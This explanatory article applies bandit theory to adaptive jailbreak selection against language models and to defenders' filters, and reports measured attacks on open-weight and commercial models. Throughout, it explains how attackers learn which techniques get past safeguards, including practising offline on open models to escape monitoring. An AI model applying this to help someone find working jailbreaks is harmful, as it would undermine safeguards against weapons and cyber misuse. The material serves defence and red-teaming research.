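# Adversarial bandit theory and the defence of language models against adaptive jailbreak selection

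## Jailbreak selection as a repeated choice with partial feedback

A jailbreak technique is a reusable way of rewording a forbidden request so that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may answer it. Companies that run these models try to prevent harmful answers by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and watching accounts for signs of abuse. Many techniques circulate in public, and the ones that work differ from model to model. Someone who wants a harmful answer therefore tends to have a long list of techniques and little idea which still work.

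The attacker considered here cannot look inside the model or its filters, and can only send a query, read the reply and decide what to send next. Mathematicians have studied this kind of repeated choice for decades as the multi-armed bandit problem. Their theorems limit how fast such an attacker can learn and how much a defender can slow them down. Weak safeguards can now delay a model's release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage.

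### The bandit model

The bandit problem is named after the "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of these machines, each with its own unknown payouts, and must decide where to put the next coin. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the problem to a 1933 paper by Thompson on clinical trials, where a doctor must choose which of several treatments for a disease to give the next patient.

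For the attacker, each arm is a jailbreak technique. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) built a working experiment on this framing in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*. Let K be the number of techniques and T the number of queries. Query t goes as follows.

1. The attacker picks one technique, $I_t$, out of the K, possibly with the help of a random draw.
2. The defence, in whatever state it is in at that moment, fixes a result for every technique: $x_{i,t} = 1$ if technique i would now produce a harmful answer, and $x_{i,t} = 0$ if it would not.
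3. The attacker sees $x_{I_t,t}$, the result of the technique they chose, and no other.

In the usual statement of the problem, which *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) spells out, the opponent may know the learner's whole method and everything that has happened so far, but must settle the results before learning the outcome of the current random draw. A filter that reads each request before deciding still obeys this rule, because the company set up the filter before the request arrived and the list of results already describes what the filter would do with each technique. The list also accounts for differences between requests. If the seventh request is unusually hard to get past the safeguards, the seventh column has more zeros.

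Step 3 makes the problem hard. Researchers call it bandit feedback and contrast it with full information, where the learner finds out after each round the reward every option would have given. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* covers both. An attacker could get full information by sending every request K times, once with each technique. With 100 techniques and 1,000 requests, this takes 100,000 queries instead of 1,000, and account monitoring looks for such bursts of near-identical forbidden requests.

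The attacker has to split their queries between techniques they know little about (exploration) and whatever has worked best so far (exploitation). If they explore too little, they may settle on a mediocre technique and leave a better one untried, but if they explore too much, they waste queries on techniques that have already failed many times.

### Regret

The standard yardstick for a learner is regret: the number of successes they missed compared with the best single option, judged against the results as they actually unfolded. In symbols,

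$$R_T = \max_{i=1,\dots,K} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{i,t} \; - \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_{I_t,t}.$$

The first term is the highest score the attacker could have achieved by using a single technique for every query. The second is the score the attacker actually achieved.

For example, suppose a company runs one filter for the first three queries and another for the next three, and an attacker has three techniques. The table shows all eighteen results, with the six that the attacker saw in bold.

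| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Query 5 | Query 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | **0** | **0** | 0 | 2 |
| Technique 2 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 3 |
| Technique 3 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attacker tried technique 3, then technique 2, then technique 1, which worked. They stayed with technique 1 for two more queries after the filter changed, then went back to technique 2. In total, the attacker succeeded twice. Using technique 2 throughout would have succeeded three times, so the regret is one.

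The best single fixed technique is a modest benchmark. An attacker who had used technique 1 under the first filter and technique 2 under the second would have scored five. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), which gave the adversarial version its modern form, points out that no learner can keep up with every possible sequence of choices when the results are arbitrary. A learner can manage the comparison with a single fixed option. Regret can even be negative if the learner happens to switch at the right moments.

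Low regret does not mean much harm, either. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{attacker's successes} = \text{score of the best single technique} - \text{regret},$$

and an attacker facing a perfect defence has zero regret and zero successes. The equation also shows the two things a defender can work on. Better safeguards lower the first term. Anything that keeps the attacker from finding out which technique is best raises the second. A company could of course drive the first term to zero by refusing every request, but it has customers to keep. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make the same remark about the owner of a rigged casino, who could set all the payouts to zero and would then have no gamblers.

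Most theorems show that some method keeps regret "sublinear", meaning that $R_T/T$ shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. Over many queries, such a learner does about as well per query as if it had used the best single technique from the start.

### Oblivious and adaptive opponents

Bandit theory calls whatever fills in the table the adversary, or opponent. It need not be malicious, and could even be the weather. The earliest models assumed that each arm pays out at random with a fixed probability. Auer and colleagues dropped that assumption and allowed any table.

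It matters for defence whether the table depends on what the attacker does. An oblivious defence behaves the same way whatever this attacker did before, though it can still change over time and randomise. The company in the table above is oblivious if it changed filters according to a timetable. It would also be oblivious if it had tossed a coin before each query to decide which filter to run.

An adaptive defence responds to the attacker's choices. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses a very simple adaptive opponent that remembers only the first move. A jailbreak equivalent might be a company that recognises one well-known technique, permanently blocks any account whose first query uses it, and leaves all other accounts alone.

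If an attacker opens with that technique and then sends 999 more queries, all 999 fail because the account is already blocked. Every other technique would also have failed on those queries, so the regret over them is zero. By the standard measure the attacker has learned almost perfectly, even though their first choice was disastrous and a different opening might have brought them many successes.

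Regret compares the attacker's score with what a different technique would have scored if the defence had behaved in the same way. This comparison is sensible when the defence is oblivious. An adaptive defence would have reacted to the different queries, so the comparison describes a situation that could never occur. Arora and colleagues proposed replacing regret with policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted had the learner played differently.

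### Two ways to assign the roles

A bandit theorem has a learner and an opponent, and the attacker can be either. The attacker may be the learner, finding out which technique works while the defence determines the rewards. If the defender is the learner instead, the arms are safeguards, and the defender earns a reward whenever the chosen safeguard stops a harmful answer. The attacker then determines the rewards by choosing what to send.

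According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, the adversarial bandit problem began as a theory of how to play an unknown game against an opponent. In 1968 Baños studied players who repeat such a game and see only their own payoffs, which is the same problem as a bandit with an adaptive opponent. An attacker trying jailbreak techniques against a company that is itself trying out filters fits that description fairly well, if the company can tell which answers were harmful.

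Whether a bandit theorem is good or bad news for the defence depends on which side is the learner. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) states in passing that a learner who never randomises cannot guarantee sublinear regret against an adaptive opponent. Suppose the learner is an attacker who follows a fixed procedure, and the defence can work out which technique comes next. For each query, the defence blocks that technique and leaves the others open, so the attacker never succeeds. Over T queries, the attacker must have used at least one of the K techniques no more than T/K times, and that technique would have worked on all the remaining queries. The regret is therefore at least $T(1 - 1/K)$. With 100 techniques and 1,000 queries, the attacker misses at least 990 successes.

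This theorem helps the defence when the attacker is the learner, because a defence can shut out a predictable attacker, but it hurts the defence when the defender is the learner. Suppose a defender switches between two filters by a fixed rule, and an attacker can predict the rule and has, for each filter, a technique that gets past it but that the other would catch. The attacker always sends whatever the active filter misses, so every query gets through. Leaving the better filter on the whole time would have stopped at least half of them.

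A guarantee for the learner also applies more widely than an impossibility result, because it holds against every opponent that meets the theorem's assumptions. When the attacker is the learner, a company therefore cannot escape the guarantee by designing a cleverer defence that still meets those assumptions. An impossibility result shows only that some opponent defeats the learner. It is useful to a defender who can build that opponent, but often nobody would want to. For example, the defence in the proof above leaves 99 techniques out of 100 open at every moment and is safe only if its predictions are perfect.

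### Many harmful answers or just one

Regret depends on the total number of successes, so it is a suitable measure for an attacker who wants many of them. For example, a fraud ring that needs thousands of scam messages cares about its average success rate across all queries, and it loses little by using the first few hundred to find a good technique.

Other attackers need one answer. The natural measure for them is first success, the number of queries until they obtain a single harmful answer:

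$$N = \min \{\, t : x_{I_t,t} = 1 \,\}.$$

An attacker who wants many answers has a reason to keep trying other techniques after the first success, since a technique that works 30% of the time is worth far more to them than one that works 10% of the time. An attacker who wants only one answer stops at the first success and doesn't need to know which technique is best.

The first successful jailbreak matters most where the harm is catastrophic. Amodei's essay names two such misuses, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and says that whether they are possible depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. If an answer supplies a missing step towards a weapon, blocking later queries does not undo the harm, because the attacker already has the answer and can share it. A filter that stops 99.5% of attempts would make a scam operation unprofitable, but it would mostly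 just delay a patient attacker who needs only one answer.

Building a weapon would probably take materials, skill and many correct answers from the model, and an attacker would need a successful jailbreak for each answer. The later successes should come faster, however, because a technique that has worked once is likely to work on the next request.

### The running example

Most of the calculations use the same invented numbers. An attacker has K = 100 techniques. Five of them each succeed on 10% of attempts, and the other 95 never succeed. The attacker does not know which five work. The calculations also assume that attempts are independent, all requests are equally hard, success rates stay constant, and the attacker can tell a harmful answer from a useless one. These assumptions are all simplifications, and a defender may be able to make any of the last three false.

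A good technique has an attack success rate of 10%, meaning that 10% of attempts with it end in a harmful answer. An attacker who picks a technique from the list at random every time has a success rate of 5/100 × 10%, or 0.5%.

Over 1,000 queries, a good technique yields 100 successes on average and random picking yields five. Researchers call this gap of 95 the pseudo-regret. Regret as defined above compares the attacker with the technique that turned out best. The luckiest of five equally good techniques would by chance score about 111, so the expected regret is about 106. Pseudo-regret never exceeds expected regret, so an upper bound on it is a weaker guarantee.

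By either count, the random picker did about as badly as an attacker on this list can, short of never succeeding. But they still obtained five harmful answers on average, and an attacker of the second kind needed only one.

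## How fast an attacker learns which technique works best

An attacker can guarantee low regret against an oblivious defence by using Exp3, a four-step method from Auer and colleagues. The name is short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation".

### Exp3 step by step

The version below is a later simplification, which *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* sets out. It counts failures instead of successes, so let $\ell_{i,t} = 1 - x_{i,t}$, which is 1 if technique i would fail on query t and 0 if it would succeed. The attacker starts by giving every technique a weight of 1, then repeats these steps for each query.

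1. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights to get a probability: $p_{i,t} = w_{i,t} / \sum_j w_{j,t}$.
2. Draw a technique $I_t$ at random with these probabilities, send the query and see whether it failed.
3. Estimate the failure of every technique. For the chosen one, divide the observed result by the probability of the choice: $\hat{\ell}_{i,t} = \ell_{i,t}/p_{i,t}$. For all the others, put $\hat{\ell}_{i,t} = 0$.
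4. Multiply each weight by $\exp(-\eta\,\hat{\ell}_{i,t})$. Only the weight of the chosen technique can change.

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate, which determines how heavily a single failure counts. The standard choice is $\eta = \sqrt{2 \ln K/(KT)}$.

With 100 techniques and 1,000 queries, $\eta$ is about 0.0096. On the first query, each technique has a 1% probability of being chosen. If the chosen technique fails, its estimated failure is 1/0.01 = 100, its weight drops to 0.38, and its probability falls to about 0.39%. If it succeeds, no weights change, so a good technique's probability rises only when other techniques fail and lose weight.

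It may seem odd to count one failure as a hundred. But the attacker sees the result of a technique with a 1% probability only about once in a hundred queries, so each sighting has to stand in for the 99 they missed. Averaged over the random draw, the estimate comes out exactly right:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\ell}_{i,t}] = p_{i,t} \cdot \frac{\ell_{i,t}}{p_{i,t}} + (1 - p_{i,t}) \cdot 0 = \ell_{i,t}.$$

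Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. Without the division, a technique the attacker used often would accumulate more failures than one they rarely used, and they would drop good techniques just for having used them often.

The estimate is very noisy because it is zero most of the time and occasionally huge. Auer and colleagues' original version mixes in some purely random choice so that a technique with an unlucky start is tried again. Even so, they warn that the regret in a single run could grow as fast as $T^{3/4}$, and they give a modified method that keeps it near $\sqrt{KT}$ with high probability. A company that faces many attackers would care mostly about the average regret.

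### What the attacker can guarantee

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the average regret of Exp3 is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta K T}{2}.$$

The first term is the cost of starting with no idea which of the K techniques is best, and a higher learning rate reduces it. The second is the cost of the noise, which a higher learning rate makes worse. The standard choice of $\eta$ makes the two equal, and the sum becomes

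$$\sqrt{2TK \ln K}.$$

The bound on regret per query is $\sqrt{2K \ln K / T}$, so an attacker has to send four times as many queries to halve it. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) attributes a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ in the bound to bandit feedback, which means that the attacker sees only the result of the technique it tried. With 100 techniques, this makes the bound ten times larger than if the attacker saw the results of all of them.

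In the running example, with 100 techniques and 1,000 queries, the formula allows 960 missed successes. The best technique only succeeds about 100 times, so the bound guarantees the attacker no successes. It guarantees some only after about 92,000 queries, when 10% of T exceeds the bound. Auer and colleagues also give a bound that is smaller when even the best technique rarely works, $2.63\sqrt{gK \ln K}$, where g is an upper limit on the best technique's successes that the attacker must know in advance. With this bound, the threshold falls to about 32,000 queries. An attacker may well learn faster than this, but no theorem about Exp3 in general guarantees it.

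### What no attacker can beat

A cleverer method would not help much in the worst case. Auer and colleagues prove that for any number of techniques and queries there is a defence against which every learner has an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\, T\}.$$

The proof uses a case in which one technique is slightly better than the rest. Suppose an attacker has $K = 100$ techniques and $T = 10{,}000$ queries, enough to try each technique 100 times. One technique, picked at random, succeeds 60% of the time, and the other 99 succeed half the time. Each of those 99 has about a 3% chance of succeeding 60 times or more in 100 tries, so about three of them will look as good as the better one. Telling them apart takes more queries, and each query spent on an ordinary technique lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1. An attacker who never found the better technique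 would miss about 1,000 successes, which is $\sqrt{KT}$.

The margin of 10 points is $\sqrt{K/T}$. The proof depends on a margin of about this size because an attacker would easily spot a technique better by much more, and would gain little from finding one better by much less. The factor of 1/20 allows for attackers who find the better technique partway through.

The two bounds differ by a constant and a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, Audibert and Bubeck removed the logarithm in 2009 with a different method, so the growth rate is known to be $\sqrt{KT}$.

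The defence in this proof causes high regret because it lets half of all attempts through. No company would want it, since the attacker collects at least 5,000 harmful answers even while failing to find the best technique. The defence also never changes or reacts to the attacker, so a defender can create the worst case for a learner without adapting.

### When success rates stay constant

If each technique has a constant success rate, as in the running example, regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T. Two well-known methods achieve this. With upper confidence bounds (UCB), the attacker estimates the highest success rate that is still plausible for each technique given the results so far, then uses the technique with the highest estimate. With Thompson sampling, which comes from the 1933 paper on clinical trials, the attacker keeps a probability distribution over each technique's success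 rate, draws one rate from each, and uses the technique with the highest draw.

Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 how much regret remains unavoidable for any method that does well on every such problem. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give the result for techniques that either succeed or fail. In the long run, regret is at least about

$$\ln T \sum_{i:\,\mu_i < \mu^*} \frac{\mu^* - \mu_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i, \mu^*)},$$

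where $\mu_i$ is the success rate of technique i, $\mu^*$ is the highest success rate, and kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can tell two success rates apart.

In the running example, the formula means that the attacker has to keep trying each useless technique until a technique with a 10% success rate would have had only a one in T chance of failing that many times in a row. For a million queries, this takes 131 failures per technique, because $0.9^{131}$ is about one in a million. The 95 useless techniques use up about 12,500 queries, so the attacker loses about 1,250 successes out of a possible 100,000. The Exp3 bound for the same numbers is about 30,300 lost successes.

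The logarithmic and square-root results are compatible. Auer and colleagues explain that the logarithmic result holds the success rates constant while T grows, so any gap between two techniques eventually becomes detectable. In the square-root lower bound, the gap depends on T and is always just small enough to go undetected.

An attacker who assumes constant success rates may never catch up with the best technique. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that UCB, which makes this assumption, can have regret proportional to T on some sequences of results. They also describe a method that comes close to the guarantees for both constant and changing success rates, so a defender cannot count on the attacker making the wrong assumption.

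### A measured attack on 15 models

In June 2026, Shukla and colleagues measured how well such learning works on real language models. They tested 70 published techniques on 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They collected each model's reply to each of 11,279 harmful requests under every technique, about 12 million replies in all, and had another language model judge which were harmful. With this complete table of results, they could show a learner one entry per request and still calculate exactly how much it had missed.

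The learner trained on 9,036 requests and was then tested on 1,239 new ones without further learning. Averaged over the models, the success rate on the new requests was 27 percentage points higher with Exp3 than with random choice, and 37 points higher with Thompson sampling.

For 70 techniques and 9,036 queries the Exp3 bound is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 9{,}036 \times 70 \times \ln 70} \approx 2{,}320$$

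missed successes, or 0.26 per query. The lower bound for the same numbers is only 40. In practice learners did far better than the Exp3 guarantee. On the one model for which Shukla and colleagues plot regret in detail, Thompson sampling had almost none.

The guarantee is loose because it has to hold for the worst possible table, and the real table was much easier to learn from. The requests came in random order, so success rates stayed roughly constant throughout. The techniques also differed a great deal, and 16 of the 70 succeeded at least 60% of the time on average, so a learner was very likely to find a good one. In the worst case, only one technique is better than the rest, and only by a tiny margin.

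Learning mattered most on models with unusual weaknesses. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, techniques that did best on other models succeeded about 6% of the time, while Thompson sampling reached 49%. A defender who blocks the best-known techniques may still be vulnerable to an attacker who finds less obvious ones.

However, many of these models were weakly defended to begin with. The test requests produced harmful answers 44% of the time with no technique. When Shukla and colleagues removed the 60 best techniques, several learners still succeeded about half the time with the remaining ten, against roughly 20% for random choice. But half is not much more than 44%, so the techniques may account for little of that success.

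Allowing several tries per request raised the success rate further. When given five different techniques the learner had found, at least one worked on up to 97% of requests, averaged across the models. For an attacker who needs only one answer, this figure is more relevant than the single-try success rate.

Without the practice phase, performance fell sharply. The learners then had only the 1,239 test requests to learn from, and the Exp3 bound for so few queries is 0.69 per query instead of 0.26. A full-information learner did about as well as before, which fits the theory because seeing all 70 results removes the factor of $\sqrt{K}$, here about 8.

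### Learning on one model and attacking another

An attacker can practise on a model other than the target. Shukla and colleagues also had Exp3 learn on one model and then used the result on another.

| Model used for learning | Model attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | about 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B | about 82% |
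| Llama 3.1 8B | Grok | 21% |

Gemma is a family of open-weight models from Google, and Llama is one from Meta. When the attacker learned on a smaller model from the same family or on a competitor's model, its success rate fell by only a few points. Changing the subject of the requests also had little effect, as average success rates changed by at most about 6 points when the attacker learned on five subject areas and was tested on a sixth.

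An attacker can run an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company monitors their queries, and use it to learn which jailbreak technique works best. The target model's safeguards can then monitor only the queries the attacker sends afterwards.

Grok, a proprietary model from xAI, was much harder to attack. The 21% success rate came from a small trial, and success varied a lot with the model's settings and even with the time of day. It is also unclear how much of that success came from learning, since random choice would have succeeded on some requests. The result does show that what an attacker learns on a small open model can be of some use against a commercial one, but the high success rates in the rest of the table should not be assumed to apply to commercial systems.

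The main experiment by Shukla and colleagues also made things easy for the attacker. The models always gave the same reply to the same input, so the table of results never changed. There were no query limits or bans, and no safeguard reacted to the attack. The same judge supplied the learner's feedback and did the final scoring, so the learner was trained on the same standard of success used to evaluate it.

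### A defence that changes on a timetable

The Exp3 guarantee holds even when the defence changes over time. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states it for any sequence of results "fixed in advance". A company that changes its filters every night according to a plan, however complicated, produces such a sequence. Given enough queries, the attacker will still do nearly as well as the best single technique over the whole period.

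A timetable can still make that technique less effective. Suppose the company in the running example has two filters. Filter A completely blocks three of the five good techniques, filter B blocks the other two, and running both together would refuse too many legitimate requests. If either filter is always on, at least one good technique keeps its 10% success rate and succeeds 100,000 times in a million queries. If the company alternates between the filters, each good technique is blocked half the time, so the best one succeeds about 50,000 times.

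The bound on regret stays at 30,300, so an attacker using Exp3 can expect at least 19,700 harmful answers under the timetable, compared with at least 69,700 under a single filter. The timetable helps the company by lowering the score of the best single technique, but it does nothing to stop the attacker from learning. An attacker who worked out the timetable could switch techniques whenever the filter changed and get back to 10%. Dynamic regret accounts for this possibility by comparing the attacker's results with those of the best option at each moment.

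Timetables do more damage to attackers who stop testing techniques early. One such attacker tries all 70 techniques on the first 129 requests, which takes about 9,030 queries, and then uses only the most successful one. Shukla and colleagues found an order of requests in which a poor technique looked best at the start. With that order, this attacker succeeded on only 5.1% of the test requests on Llama 3.1 70B, while an attacker using Thompson sampling succeeded on 67.2%. A company could produce a similar effect by leaving a weak technique unblocked at first and blocking it later, but an attacker using Exp3 would recover.

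### Defenders who use the same learning

Companies can use these methods to red-team their own models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses before someone else does. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) at the bank Capital One used a relative of Thompson sampling to guide red-teaming in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They wanted to find weaknesses to patch and examples for safety training.

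Their learner had 10,000 queries to choose among combinations of some 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 techniques. With two techniques per request, there are more than 8 trillion combinations. When the number of options K is larger than the number of queries T, the general lower bound on regret becomes T/20, so in the worst case regret per query never shrinks. Bandit theory in its basic form treats techniques as unrelated, but real ones are often related. The learner got round the bound by using a small neural network to predict the success of a combination from its similarity to others it had tried.

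| Model attacked | Random combinations | Guided by learning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25% | 57% |
| Llama 3 70B | 9% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 56% |

These success rates cover all 10,000 queries, including the early ones when the learner had no information. They come from a setting that favoured exploitation, while one that favoured exploration reached only 36%, 16% and 25%.

Red-teaming also aims to find a variety of weaknesses, because finding the same one a thousand times is of little use to a safety team. Zymet and colleagues therefore barred the learner from reusing any combination that had already worked. An outside attacker would have no reason to follow this rule. But defenders have the advantage of being able to run as many queries against their own model as their budget allows, with no risk of a ban.

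## How many queries it takes to find one working jailbreak

Regret matters little to an attacker who needs only one harmful answer. Bandit theorists call such a search pure exploration, because they judge the learner only by what it finds in the end.

### The wait for the first success

Suppose each query succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The first n queries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of a success within n queries is

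$$P(N \le n) = 1 - (1-p)^n,$$

and the average wait is 1/p queries. In the running example, an attacker who picks from the 100 techniques at random succeeds on 0.5% of queries, so they wait 200 queries on average. Individual waits vary widely. About 5% of such attackers succeed within ten queries and half within 139, but it takes 598 queries before 95% of them have succeeded.

The average number of queries needed to find a working jailbreak is inversely proportional to p, the success rate of the good techniques. If a better safeguard cuts p from 10% to 1%, the average rises from 200 queries to 2,000.

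### When choosing cleverly beats random trial

Until the first success, every result is a failure, so any method the attacker uses amounts to a list of techniques to try in order until one works. An attacker who learns from each result may therefore gain less than expected over one who picks at random.

In the best such list, the attacker always picks a technique with the fewest failures so far, because each failure makes a technique slightly less likely to be one of the five good ones. The attacker therefore tries all 100 techniques once, then all of them a second time, and so on. This order gives the shortest possible average wait, 191 queries instead of 200. Exp3 behaves similarly, since it lowers the probability of choosing a technique after each failure.

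An attacker who tries each technique 29 times before moving on needs about 490 queries on average to find a working jailbreak. That is more than an attacker who picks techniques at random needs, because the persistent attacker usually works through many useless techniques before reaching a good one.

Adaptive choice reduces the number of queries needed after the first success. If an attacker needs answers to ten different requests, picking techniques at random takes about 2,000 queries. An attacker who cycles through the list of techniques until one works, then uses it for the other nine requests, needs about 281 queries, of which 191 go to the first request and 90 to the rest.

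An attacker who knows something about the techniques in advance also needs fewer queries. If practice on an open-weight model has narrowed the list to ten techniques that include all five good ones, random choice succeeds on 5% of queries, and the average number of queries needed falls to 20. The attacker learns more from each failure when techniques are similar, because the failure of one is evidence against the others like it. Failures are also more informative when the reply shows how close the attempt came.

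### Finding the best technique

A fraud ring that plans to send many thousands of queries wants to find the best technique, which takes many more queries than finding one that works. A technique with a 10% success rate fails 29 times in a row with probability $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%, so 29 tries produce at least one success about 95% of the time. Testing all 100 techniques this way takes at most 2,900 queries, or about 2,800 on average if the attacker stops testing each technique once it works. This finds all five good techniques 79% of the time.

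This only separates the techniques that work from those that don't. If one of the five techniques succeeded 12% of the time and another 10%, the attacker would have to try each about 1,400 times to have a 95% chance of seeing more successes from the better one.

The general problem is called best-arm identification. In the fixed-budget version, the learner has T queries and must then name one technique, and the aim is to make the probability of naming the wrong one as small as possible. Audibert and Bubeck studied this problem in 2010. They measured its difficulty by

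$$H = \sum_{i:\,\mu_i < \mu^*} \frac{1}{(\mu^* - \mu_i)^2},$$

where $\mu^*$ is the highest success rate and the sum runs over all the techniques with a lower one. A technique that is nearly as good as the best contributes a lot to H, because the attacker has to try it many times to rule it out.

Audibert and Bubeck's method divides the budget into rounds and drops the technique with the worst record after each round. Its probability of error falls at least as fast as roughly $\exp(-T/(H \ln K))$. For some years, the best lower bound was of the order of $\exp(-T/H)$, which left open whether a better method could avoid the factor of ln K. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no method can avoid this factor on every problem unless it is given H in advance. For 100 techniques, the factor is about 4.6.

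An attacker will not know H, since it depends on the success rates they are trying to find. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) points out that several fixed-budget methods cannot run without it. *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification* (Degenne, 2023) shows that no single method achieves the best possible rate on every problem, even when there are only two techniques and each try either succeeds or fails. For tasks where one method does, an attacker could reach the same rate by fixing the number of tries per technique in advance, if they happened to choose the right numbers, so the gain from adapting is limited here too.

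### Why the formula overstates the cost

In the running example, each of the 95 useless techniques is 10 points worse than the best, so H is 95 × 100 = 9,500. With the constants that Carpentier and Locatelli give for Audibert and Bubeck's method, the attacker needs about 610,000 queries for a 95% guarantee. But 2,900 queries would give every technique 29 tries.

Some of this difference comes from loose constants, but much of it comes from the squared gap. H depends only on the difference between two success rates, while the number of tries needed also depends on how noisy the results are. Over 100 tries, a technique with a 50% success rate typically succeeds 45 to 55 times, and that variation can easily hide a 10-point gap. A technique with a 0% success rate has no such variation, so one success by another technique is enough to show that the other is better.

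The table gives the number of tries each of two techniques needs before the better one comes out ahead with 95% probability.

| Success rates | 1/gap² | Tries of each technique |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 100 | about 140 |
| 0% and 10% | 100 | 29 |
| 10% and 12% | 2,500 | about 1,400 |
| 0% and 1% | 10,000 | 299 |

When the useless techniques never work, the gap is simply the working technique's success rate, and the number of tries needed to find that technique grows with 1/gap instead of 1/gap². A technique that works 1% of the time therefore takes ten times as many tries to find as one that works 10% of the time, whereas the 1/gap² formula gives a hundred times as many.

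Against a well-defended model, where most techniques almost never work, a defender who relied on the gap-based measure H would greatly overestimate how many queries the search takes. The lower bounds do not contradict this. Carpentier and Locatelli prove theirs using techniques that succeed between 25% and 75% of the time, where the results are noisiest. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) derives Audibert and Bubeck's gap-based lower bound from a more general one that uses the whole distribution of results.

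### Attackers who can invent new techniques

So far the attacker has had a fixed list of K techniques. Real attackers can combine old techniques or invent new ones, so K has no obvious limit. Bounds that grow with K are then uninformative, but the first-success formula still applies.

If an attacker tries each new technique they come up with once, the average number of queries to the first success depends on the share of techniques that are good and how often those work. If 5% are good and a good one succeeds 10% of the time, 0.5% of queries succeed and the first success takes 200 queries on average, almost the same as with a list of 100. The average would also be 200 with a list of a million techniques if 50,000 of them were good, but it would be two million if only five were.

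If inventing new techniques takes no effort, the attacker should never try one twice. A new technique succeeds with probability 0.5%, but one that has failed once succeeds with probability 0.45%, because the failure is slight evidence that it is useless. If inventing a technique takes as much effort as sending 20 queries, finding a jailbreak takes the equivalent of 4,200 queries on average when the attacker tries each technique once, but only about 870 when the attacker tries each up to 15 times.

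In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI measured the share of good techniques on commercial models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). They started with 67 building blocks, most from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million different jailbreaks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking. The costs are for random search, and those for the last two models come from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

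| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of random combinations were universal, so an attacker would need to test about 16 to find one. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, they would need to test about 56 combinations. Neither number depends on the total number of possible combinations, which is 100 million. But testing each combination takes many queries, because the attacker has to try it on a range of requests.

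Expertise raised the share to 77% on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the red-teamer's advantage came from knowing which building blocks tend to work. Random and expert combinations did well in the same areas, so the red-teamer mainly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, a run of 1,000 failures suggests that the share of techniques that work is below about 0.3%, and possibly zero. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) proved that some jailbreak always exists even after safety training, assuming among other things that the training leaves the model able to produce harmful answers. Their proof does not give the share of techniques that work, so it can't be used to estimate how many queries a search would take. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which they expect to do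 better against strong defences.

### Why some requests hold out

The calculations above assume that all requests are equally hard, but in practice they are not. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues tried each of a set of harmful requests many times and found that success followed a power law. Once most requests have succeeded, the share that still fail after $n$ attempts is proportional to $n^{-b}$ for some constant $b$. This share falls much more slowly than the $(1-p)^n$ in the first-success formula.

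Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the data from that study to explain the discrepancy. The failure probability for each request did fall exponentially, as the formula predicts, and the power law appeared only in the average over requests. The share of requests not yet jailbroken after n attempts is roughly the share whose success probability per attempt, p, is below 1/n, because nearly all requests with p well above 1/n have been jailbroken by then and nearly all those with p well below it have not. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to $p^{b-1}$, this share is proportional to $n^{-b}$.

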